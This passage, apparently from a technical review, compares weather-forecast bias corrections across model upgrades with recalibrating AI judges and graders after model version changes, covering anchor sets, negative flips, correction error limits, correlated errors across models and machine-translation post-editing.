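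The table compares these methods for a hypothetical upgrade that removes a warm bias of 2 °C. In this example, daily random errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 °C, there were 440 old cases and no parallel run, and updateable MOS gives new cases their maximum weight. The middle columns show how much too cold the corrected forecasts are on average, and the last column shows the typical random error in the estimated bias.

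| Correction | After 10 days (°C) | After 30 days (°C) | After 60 days (°C) | Random error in the estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old equation, unchanged | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Updateable MOS | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 30-day window | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kalman filter, k = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Previous day's error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

For a jump this large, the window and the Kalman filter are clearly better than updateable MOS. For a small jump, their extra noise adds more error than their faster response removes. Thirty days after the upgrade, updateable MOS would have a lower mean squared error than the 30-day window if the bias had changed by less than about 0.4 °C. The comparison also covers only a constant bias. A regression with several predictors needs more data because it has more coefficients to estimate.

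The simple, daily updated regression that Kalnay compared with MOS was a Kalman filter with one predictor, and it stabilized after only a few days. Canada tried Kalman filters in the 1990s but chose updateable MOS because it was easier to run and could use many predictors, while the filters were hard to apply to categories such as cloud cover.

### Frozen models and reforecasts

A weather service can keep its corrections working by continuing to run the old model unchanged. The United States did this with its Nested Grid Model (NGM). According to the National Weather Service's *Plan for Removal of NGM-LAMP* (2007), nobody had modified the model since 1991 or its MOS equations since 1995, so neither benefited from later advances in modelling. The service withdrew the MOS forecasts in March 2009, as MDL's *Change Log* records.

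Another option is to run the current model on past dates to produce "reforecasts". Developers can compare these with what happened and fit a correction to years of data from a single version of the model. In *Reforecasts*, Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen did this with an American model from 1998. They produced 15 forecasts for every day since 1979, on a coarse grid with points roughly 200 km apart. They also kept running the same model so that they could correct its new forecasts.

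To forecast rain, they searched the reforecasts for those most similar to today's forecast and counted how often heavy rain had fallen on those dates. This corrected errors that differed from place to place. In one storm, the method raised the forecast near Mount Shasta in California, where the model usually predicted too little rain. It lowered the forecast at nearby Medford, Oregon, which is sheltered by mountains that the model's grid smoothed away.

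In the winters of 2002 and 2003, these corrected forecasts were much more skilful than the raw output of the newer American ensemble, which had a finer grid. In a reply with the same main title, *Reforecasts*, Glahn (2008) pointed out that this comparison favoured the old model because only its forecasts had been corrected. The experiment did not answer what he thought was the important question: whether 25 years of forecasts from a frozen model that needed little computing were more useful than perhaps five years from the model in actual use, even if that model had changed somewhat.

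The value of a long record depends on what the user wants to forecast. Hamill and colleagues found that using 24 years of reforecasts instead of three helped little in forecasting 2.5 mm of rain in a day, but helped noticeably for 25 mm, because a short record contains few similar storms. *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts* (Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, 2008) reports that short-range temperature forecasts didn't need a large sample, while rain and longer-range temperature forecasts benefited from one.

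The main drawback of reforecasts is the computing time they take. Each new version of the model needs its own set, and the service could otherwise use that time to run a finer model. The European Centre and the US weather service still run hundreds of reforecasts every week, according to *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*.

### Calculating the new correction from theory

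That paper also tries to avoid reforecasts by calculating how an upgrade should change the correction. It uses a form of MOS with only two coefficients:

corrected forecast = α + β × forecast

β = (standard deviation of observations) / (standard deviation of forecasts)

α = (mean observation) − β × (mean forecast)

An upgrade doesn't change the weather, so the only new quantities needed are the mean and standard deviation of the new model's forecasts. If the change to the model's equations is small and known exactly, response theory, a technique from physics, can estimate these from runs of the old model. The calculation tracks how the change would slightly alter each old forecast, then averages the effects.

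In the simulated atmosphere, the adjusted correction was almost as good as one fitted to the new model for forecasts up to about four days ahead. Beyond that, a few forecasts responded so strongly to the change that the averages became unreliable, but at that range even the fitted correction didn't help.

However, 20 reforecasts with the new model also gave good estimates of the coefficients, so the paper concedes that its method cannot really compete with reforecasts in this case. The method also requires a formula for the change and a linearised version of the model, which only someone with access to the model's equations could produce.

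### Notice, test forecasts and observations

The American and Canadian developers could prepare for the 2001 upgrades because they received forecasts from the new models weeks before the switch. They also worked closely enough with the modellers to report problems. In the American case, these reports improved the model as well as the correction.

Weather services still give such notice, including to outside users. The US National Weather Service is replacing a regional model called NAM, so the MOS forecasts based on it must end too. Its *Proposed Termination NAM MOS* (2025) warned that this would affect some aviation forecasts that used NAM MOS as an input. When users asked whether delays to the new model's test forecasts would leave them enough time, the service agreed to postpone the switch. Its *RRFS and REFS Implementation* (2026) scheduled the test forecasts to start on 11 August and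 the switch for 6 October.

Canada's system could start using the new data after eight weeks of daily forecasts, but those weeks would reveal nothing about winter. A March test revealed the American snow error, which a summer test might have missed. Glahn therefore recommended running any new model on a few past years before adopting it, to check its performance in all seasons and to provide data for corrections.

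Parallel runs are useful only if someone can tell how accurate the test forecasts are. A month of daily highs at 330 stations gives nearly 10,000 comparisons of forecasts with observations at each lead time, and even an eight-day forecast can be checked after eight days.

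## What happens to corrections when an AI model is replaced

A weather service chooses when to change its forecast model and can warn the people who correct its forecasts. How much warning an AI deployer gets depends partly on the name its software uses to request a model. A dated name, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, refers to one version, and developers call using one "pinning". An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer model, so the model can change without any change to the deployer's software.

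Pinning delays an update but doesn't prevent it. Xu and Wu (2026) note in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that providers retire models on published schedules, and customers must then move to a successor or lose access. Access can also end in the middle of a project. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score school essays through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones, because partway through the provider classed it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's.

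Even a model pinned to one version can change slightly, because the provider may alter the software that runs it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, therefore treat only downloaded open models as truly fixed. To detect unannounced changes, Sunkavalli sent every model the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the work, with the randomness setting at zero. The GPT models that Xu and Wu tested don't accept that setting, so users of those models would have to compare averages over repeated calls.

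### Three ways an update can change a judge's scores

Zhang and Yang describe an AI judge's score as a weighted sum passed through a scale:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight that criterion gets. The offset b raises or lowers every total by the same amount. The function g turns the total into a reported score without changing the order. An update can change the offset, the weights or the scale, and each change requires a different response.

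In an invented example, the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight. The last three columns show the scores after three different updates.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Offset lowered by 1 | Soundness weighted 0.8 | Scale flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

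If only the offset has moved, adding 1 to every new score restores the old ones. If the weights have changed, no rule can convert old scores into new ones using the scores alone, because A and B both used to score 6 and now score 7.2 and 6. C has also dropped from first place to third. The user has to rescore A, B and C with the new judge to compare them with new proposals. If the scale has been flattened, every proposal gets the same score, so no correction can separate them and the user shouldn't rely on the new judge at all.

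Users cannot see the model's individual assessments and weights. They can work out which kind of change has occurred, but not which criterion gained weight.

### Three open models

Zhang and Yang tested which changes occur in practice by having old and new versions of three open models score research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Expert reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and recorded their flaws. Of the 348 proposals, 48 formed an anchor set, a fixed set of cases that every new version scores so that users can compare versions. The anchor set contained 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones.

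| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on anchors (standard deviations) | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Mean shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
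| Rank correlation of each version with its own repeat (old, new) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen's shift was mainly in the offset, but it was harder to correct than the table suggests. A linear rule fitted to 24 anchors overcorrected, leaving an error as large as the original in the opposite direction. When Zhang and Yang fitted the rule to 40 random proposals, it typically removed about three-quarters of the mean shift. Anchors chosen because they are clearly good or bad are useful for testing a judge, but a correction needs to be fitted to cases like those it will be applied to.

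The rule did little to correct the scores of individual proposals, even when it was fitted to all of them. Much of the remaining difference between the Qwen versions was random. When Zhang and Yang repeated the scoring, the differences on individual proposals correlated only 0.25 with those in the first round. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so its changes were mostly systematic.

Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient on the strongest third. Zhang and Yang take this as a sign that the weights changed. A steeper scale could produce the same pattern, so the weak rank correlation between versions is better evidence of that change. Features of the proposals, such as length, predicted 46% of the variance in the differences between versions. In principle, a regression like MOS could use these features, but some were the reviewers' own ratings,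 which a user wouldn't have for a new proposal.

The change in order was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A deployer who kept Gemma 3 to protect an existing correction would have had scores that matched the reviewers' ratings less closely.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% was largely arbitrary. Two lists drawn at random would differ in 70% of their entries, not far above the 59% in the table. Someone who read a few of the model's reviews could easily have missed the problem, because it wrote a different justification for each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones.

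Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in the model's scores. On 48 pieces of code, the same model scored normally, though more leniently than its predecessor. A judge that passes a test on one task and prompt may therefore fail on another.

Newer models may simply know more about the proposals, so Zhang and Yang also gave both versions the same background facts. This hardly changed the gap between versions, and irrelevant facts had a similar effect. But the background facts covered few of the proposals' flaws, so expert notes might have helped more.

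### A test before switching

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the judges. It asks three questions in order:

1. Has the scale flattened? If more than half of the new scores have the same value, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations, do not use the new judge.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with its own repeat, score the cases again or keep the old judge.
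3. Has the offset moved? If the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, recalibrate.

They settled on these thresholds after seeing results from the three open models, then tried the test on two pairs of commercial models, using 288 calls per pair. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two disagreed on 12.5% of decisions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash, and they disagreed on 16.7%. Neither new model's scale had flattened, so the recommendation in both cases was to recalibrate.

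For the GPT pair, they checked this advice on 220 more proposals. The shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. It couldn't change which proposals made the top 30%, because it didn't change their order.

This trial used only the checks for a flattened scale and for disagreement. The GPT versions' rankings of the anchors correlated at 0.85 with each other, and at 0.89 and 0.92 with their own repeats. By the second question, the user should have rescored the proposals. All three open-model updates also fail on that question, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang classify as mainly a change of offset. Applied strictly, the question would therefore require rescoring after every update for which they made this comparison. Users who only need pass-or-fail decisions may accept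 some reordering, but those who select the top few cases should be stricter.

About 24 anchors were enough to classify the working judges, as long as the anchors included both sound and flawed cases. Zhang and Yang recommend using a larger sample to check results close to a threshold, such as the GPT pair's 12.5%.

### How severe AI essay graders are

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit measured severity, or how far a grader's scores tend to fall below a reference. Twelve AI judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times on the 1,000-point scale of ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that mark practice essays, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on them.

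On four sets of English essays, the eleven judges' average scores spread over 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing eleven judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

Correlation with human scores doesn't show these differences, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Portuguese essays. The table shows the results of the audit's five version changes. Weighted kappa measures agreement and, unlike correlation, is lower when one grader is consistently harsher.

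| Version change | Change in mean score (points) | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

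Correlation never fell, so a school that monitored only correlation would have missed the 133-point drop in Claude Sonnet's scores. A correction can also become wrong because the new model is better. Amazon's Nova Lite gave scores that averaged 148 points below people's, while Nova 2 Lite's averaged only 23 below. A school that kept adding 148 points after the switch would have given marks that averaged 125 points too high.

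### What anchor essays repaired

Sunkavalli tested how well human-scored anchor essays could correct the judges. The simplest correction adds each judge's average shortfall on the anchors to its later scores. Averaged over the judges, the typical error (root-mean-square) on other essays was 191 points before correction. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A linear correction, which also adjusts the spread of the scores, reduced the error to 154 with 100 anchors. A more flexible correction that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted noise.

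Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under the uncorrected Nova Lite. Correction with 100 anchors cut these wrongful fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the judge's decisions were still wrong.

Anchors worked much better for averages. If a school had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, the second group's average would have appeared 133 points lower. Correcting each version with 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, and a single school's result would usually be within 13 points of the truth.

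A correction also applies to only one marking scheme. When Sunkavalli had the judges give the same essays a single overall score instead of five sub-scores, their severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. For some judges, this change was as large as the difference in severity between the Portuguese and English essays.

### Detecting a shift with 20 essays

A user can detect a version shift without human scores. The user sends the same essays to both versions, or compares new scores with stored ones, and tests whether the average difference is zero. Because each essay is compared with itself, differences in quality between essays cancel out.

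With 20 essays, this test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. It needed about 100 essays to reliably detect the 19-point shift in Claude Opus. If the differences on individual essays have standard deviation s, a test on m essays has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 × s/√m. In the audit, s ranged from 47 to 104 points, so the smallest shift that a 20-essay test would reliably detect was between about 29 and 65 points.

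The test shows only that the scores have changed. The user still needs human scores to find out whether they moved towards or away from the right answers, but can collect these in advance.

### Right before, wrong after

An update can also change which questions a model gets right. A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so accuracy can change little even when there are many of both.

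Published negative flip rates use two different denominators. If the old model got 80 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 8 of those 80 wrong, the rate is 8% of all questions or 10% of the questions the old model got right.

Many apparent flips are random. If both versions answer a question correctly 70% of the time, a single run of each will show a negative flip 21% of the time. To separate real changes from chance, Xu and Wu ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a change as reliable only if it was statistically significant and the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points.

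| | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5: expert knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5: hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5: following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol: expert knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol: hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol: following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

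Every comparison contained reliable changes in both directions. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, the same procedure found essentially none. The shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for these models.

A deployer who asks each question only once would misjudge many of these changes. Xu and Wu sampled one of each model's 50 answers to each question and found 175 negative flips across all their comparisons. Only 87 of these were on questions that had become reliably worse, and the single answers missed another 115 such questions.

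Deployers may be able to undo part of a decline without changing the model. The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring rule first removed superficial formatting differences. Software that cleans up answers in the same way would lose little from the switch, but failures would be more frequent in software that needs an exact format.

Skipping a version can also reduce disruption. Results changed reliably on 23% of mathematics questions between GPT-5.4 and 5.5, and on 24% between 5.5 and 5.6 Sol, but on only 15% between 5.4 and 5.6 Sol. The second update reversed some of the changes from the first.

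### Predicting which answers will get worse

If users could predict negative flips, they could send those cases to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether flips can be predicted in small open models, using five updates within the same model family and six benchmarks. As predictors, they compared the new model's confidence with measures of how much the two versions' probabilities or internal states differed.

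The best measure depended on the task. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while changes in the probability of the generated text helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Combining measures rarely did better than the best one alone.

The predictions were also less useful when the researchers didn't know which questions the old model had got right. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's low confidence identified negative flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly. The AUROC fell to 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions, probably because the new model also has low confidence on the many questions that both versions get wrong.

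Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but loses some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear net gain, of about three problems (1.8 percentage points) on a 164-problem programming benchmark. They chose the measure after seeing the results. The approach also fails once the provider retires the old model, and most of the measures need internal data that commercial services don't reveal.

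Xiao and colleagues trained a separate predictor of right and wrong answers on eight models' records, and it also worked on models that were not in its training data. A predictor like this may therefore be less affected by an update.

### A newer model that simulated people less well

Updates can also affect researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to complete another as that person. They checked whether scores on the two questionnaires were related in the same way as in a panel of 2,058 people.

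One study compared three releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 pairs of questionnaires. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got the direction of the relationship right for 13 pairs, while the newer Llama 3.3 did so for only 10. Llama 3.3 also had the largest average error in estimating the strength of the relationship, at 0.40, compared with 0.38 for Llama 3 and 0.32 for Llama 3.1. With so few pairs, the ranking could easily change, but the results give no reason to assume that a correction or validation for one release will hold for the next.

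### What developers can do

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. An early method for language models, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues' *MUSCLE* (2024), trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, for the new model. When the adapted model predicts the next word fragment wrongly, training pulls it towards the old model; otherwise, training keeps it close to the new one.

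When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a test of everyday language understanding, accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers were negative flips, meaning they went from right to wrong. The adapter reduced these to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The adapter helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case negative flips increased slightly. It also requires access to the parameters of both models, which users of most commercial services don't have.

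Echterhoff and colleagues argue that changes from one wrong answer to another matter too, since users may have learned to cope with the old mistake.

### When people have learned the old model's errors

When a model is updated, what people have learned about when to distrust it may no longer apply. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of an update's compatibility with users' previous experience. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), reports experiments with an abstract game in which updating to a more accurate AI could make the team perform worse. A graph in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* shows team performance falling after an update at round 75 that contradicted what players had learned.

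The assembly-line game described earlier shows how this can happen. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Suppose the AI mislabels one group that makes up 20% of the objects and labels the rest correctly. A player who has learned this overrides the AI on that group, earning nothing for those objects, and averages 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object overall.

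An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%, making it right about that group but wrong about a different 10% of objects. A player who keeps the old habit still overrides the original group, accepts correct labels for 70% of objects and accepts wrong ones for 10%. The average payoff per object falls to 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.2 cents. Once the player learns the new pattern, it rises to 3.6 cents.

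Compared with before the update, the player earns 2 cents less per object while relearning and 0.4 cents more afterwards. If relearning takes 50 objects, the player needs another 250 to make up the loss. Frequent updates could therefore leave people worse off even if every version is more accurate than the last.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training objective that penalises new errors. It lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility, though on some datasets they could improve compatibility and keep accuracy high. A deployer who can't retrain the model can at least tell users when it changes and which kinds of cases it now gets wrong.

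### A routine for deployers

Suppose a foundation uses an AI judge to score grant applications from 0 to 100, and its staff read those with a corrected score of at least 60. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow from the studies above.

The foundation builds an anchor set of 100 past applications, with 60 chosen at random, 20 that are clearly strong and 20 that have serious known flaws. Staff score each one without seeing the judge's score, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes per application. The pinned judge scores every anchor twice, and the foundation stores the results with the exact prompt.

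Having the judge rescore 20 of the random anchors each month can reveal silent changes, and it requires no new human scores. If the differences from the stored scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, this check will usually detect a shift of 5 points or more.

When the provider announces a retirement date, users can run both versions in parallel and have the new judge score every anchor twice with the same prompt. These 200 calls would cost less than a dollar at the average price in Sunkavalli's audit, about 0.4 cents a call.

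The new judge gives its most common score 12% of the time and separates strong from flawed applications well, so its scale hasn't flattened. The old and new judges' rankings correlate 0.78 with each other, about the same as each judge's rankings correlate with its own (0.80 for the old judge and 0.77 for the new one), so there is no clear sign of reordering. On the 60 random anchors, the new judge scores 6 points lower on average, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the offset has moved.

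**Refitting the correction.** Staff scored the random anchors an average of 4 points higher than the old judge did, so the foundation had been adding 4 points to the old judge's scores. It now adds 10 to the new judge's scores. If individual differences between staff and judge have a standard deviation of 15 points, the new correction has a standard error of 1.9. With the old correction, scores would have been about 6 points too low on average, and the foundation would have rejected some applications near the threshold.

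If the new judge ranked applications in a different order, the foundation would also use it to score all pending applications, so that no ranking mixed the two versions. If the new judge's scores had bunched together, the foundation would not use it. It could keep the old judge until that model was retired, test reworded instructions or another model, and return to human reading if nothing passed.

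The update requires no new human scores because the applications and the staff's judgements of them haven't changed. Scoring the anchors again is equivalent to a reforecast, which takes a lot of computing for a weather service but little here. Updateable MOS blends old and new data, but that is unnecessary here because the new judge can score the whole archive at once. The anchors should be private, however, because a judge may score familiar texts differently. In Zhang and Yang's study, Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5.

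A deployer whose AI writes answers has much more work to do. If the questions have fixed answers, software can grade the new model's responses against the old answer key. Otherwise, people have to grade the new responses, because their earlier grades apply only to the old model's answers. Grading 200 answers at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. The dated versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 that Zhang and Yang used were seven weeks apart, and a deployer who switched that often would spend over 120 hours a year on grading. Skipping every other version would halve this, if the provider kept each one available long enough.

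## How much of an AI system's error can be corrected at all

Grading new outputs and refitting a correction take time, so a deployer needs to know roughly how much error the correction could remove. More past cases help only up to a point, because a correction has to treat two cases the same way if the corrector can't tell them apart.

### The lowest error a correction can reach

In an invented example, a system answers 70 for two equally common kinds of case. The true value is 60 for one kind and 80 for the other, so the mean error is zero and the mean squared error is 100. A correction that uses only the answer has to replace every 70 with the same number, c. Its mean squared error is

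½(c − 60)² + ½(c − 80)² = 100 + (c − 70)²

The best choice is c = 70, which changes nothing. But if the corrector can also see which kind of case it is, subtracting 10 for one kind and adding 10 for the other removes the whole error.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any correction. Let Y be the true value and Z everything the corrector observes, including the system's output. A correction c(Z) gives one number to all cases with the same Z. For those cases, the expected squared error is the variance of their true values plus the squared distance between the correction and their mean. Averaging over all values of Z gives

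E[(Y − c(Z))²] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[(c(Z) − E[Y | Z])²]

The last term cannot be negative, and it is zero if the correction always equals the mean true value for that Z. So no correction can have a mean squared error below E[Var(Y | Z)], the average variance of the true value given what the corrector sees. When Z is only a stated probability, this limit is the part of the Brier score that remains after perfect recalibration. A larger calibration set improves the estimates of the means but does not lower the limit.

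Additional information can lower this limit, even if it is unreliable. Suppose a label identifies the kind of case correctly 90% of the time. Among cases labeled "60", nine in ten have a true value of 60 and the rest have 80, so the best correction is 62 and the variance is 36. The variance is also 36 among cases labeled "80", so the limit falls from 100 to 36.

Deployers can often read the system's input too, and for many tasks the input determines the right answer. A mathematics question has one right answer, so the limit is zero error for anyone who has the question. But a correction that reached zero would have to solve the problem itself. The limit depends only on what information is available, and a simple rule fitted to a few hundred cases may leave much more error.

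### Averaging repeated answers

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging repeated answers reduces run-to-run variance but not bias. Averaging can still make the bias easier to correct. Suppose the system's answers average 68 when the truth is 60 and 72 when the truth is 80, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 4. The table shows the mean squared error.

| | Uncorrected | Best straight-line correction |
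|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80 | 80 |
| Average of 16 answers | 65 | 20 |

A single answer gives too little information about the kind of case for a straight-line correction to help. The average of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 1, so averages near 68 and 72 are easy to tell apart. The best straight-line correction then multiplies the average's distance from 70 by four.

When the answer is a choice between options, users can take a majority vote across several runs. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 70% of runs, the majority of five runs is right 84% of the time. If it is right in only 30% of runs, the majority is right 16% of the time. Voting makes the model's usual answer come up more often, whether or not that answer is right.

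### Combining different models

Combining models can cancel errors that each model repeats in every run, provided the models don't share them. Suppose m models have errors with a mean of zero, the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two models. The average of their answers has

mean squared error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Using five models reduces the error to a fifth if their errors are independent, but only to 68% if the correlation between their errors is 0.6. At that correlation, adding more models cannot reduce the error below 60%.

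*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

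Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to share a mistake. Still, a user who treats agreement between models as confirmation could easily be misled. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 14% of questions and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time.

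Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces how often their errors match. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, being from the same company raised the rate at which they chose the same answer by only 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

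They found the same pattern in a task with no fixed options, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula above, averaging any number of such models would leave at least about two-thirds of the error variance. Part of the correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual rating shifts every model's error in the same direction.

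Shared errors also distort evaluation. If an AI judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, it marks a wrong answer as right when it made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. But shared errors may help a deployer who has records from several models. They could explain why Xiao and colleagues' predictor of mistakes also worked on models it was not trained on.

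### Repairing machine translations

Correction helps less if systematic errors shrink faster than random ones, as Neilley and Hanson suspected of weather models. Suppose a system's bias and the standard deviation of its random error are both 10, so subtracting the bias halves the mean squared error. If a new version halves the bias and leaves the random error unchanged, subtracting the bias removes only a fifth of the mean squared error. The smaller bias is also harder to estimate. Subtracting a bias estimated from n cases reduces the expected squared error on new cases only if bias² is greater than the random error's variance divided by n. In this example, a bias of 5 requires more than four cases and a bias of 1 requires more than 100.

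Machine translation offers nearly two decades of evidence on whether correction helps less as systems improve. In automatic post-editing, a second system learns from human corrections to repair the first system's translations. Simard, Goutte and Isabelle (2007) used statistical translation for this in *Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*. Others had proposed the idea, but they knew of no earlier implementation.

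Simard and colleagues worked with data from a Canadian government website for job advertisements. The site used a commercial translation system based on hand-written rules, and employed as many as 20 people full-time to correct its output. The system kept making the same mistakes, so these people kept making the same corrections. Simard and colleagues trained Portage, a statistical translation program, to turn the raw translations into the corrected ones, using about half a million words of examples. They also tried using Portage to translate the advertisements directly. The table shows how many edits each version needed per 100 words.

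| | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Rule-based system, corrected by Portage | 47.3 | 41.0 |
| Portage trained on job advertisements | 53.7 | 43.9 |
| The same, corrected by Portage | 53.7 | 43.9 |
| Portage trained on parliamentary debates | 76.9 | 80.1 |
| The same, corrected by Portage | 64.6 | 57.7 |

The corrector was always trained on job advertisements. It helped when the translator had not been trained on them, but made no difference to the number of edits when the translator had been trained on the same advertisements. This last result may understate what a corrector could do, because the corrector may have been trained on translations of text that was already in the translator's own training data, and those would have contained fewer errors than translations of new text.

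A deployer therefore has most to gain from correcting a general-purpose system that has not been adapted to the deployer's own material. This correction may require little data. For translation into English, about 25,000 words of corrected examples were enough to improve on the rule-based system, while Portage needed about 100,000 words to improve on it when trained to translate directly.

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, began running contests in automatic post-editing in 2015. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) reports the best results of three rounds. The phrase-based systems in the table were statistical programs like Portage, a type that neural networks were replacing at the time.

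| Translations to correct | Edits per 100 words, before | Reduction by the best corrector | Share removed |
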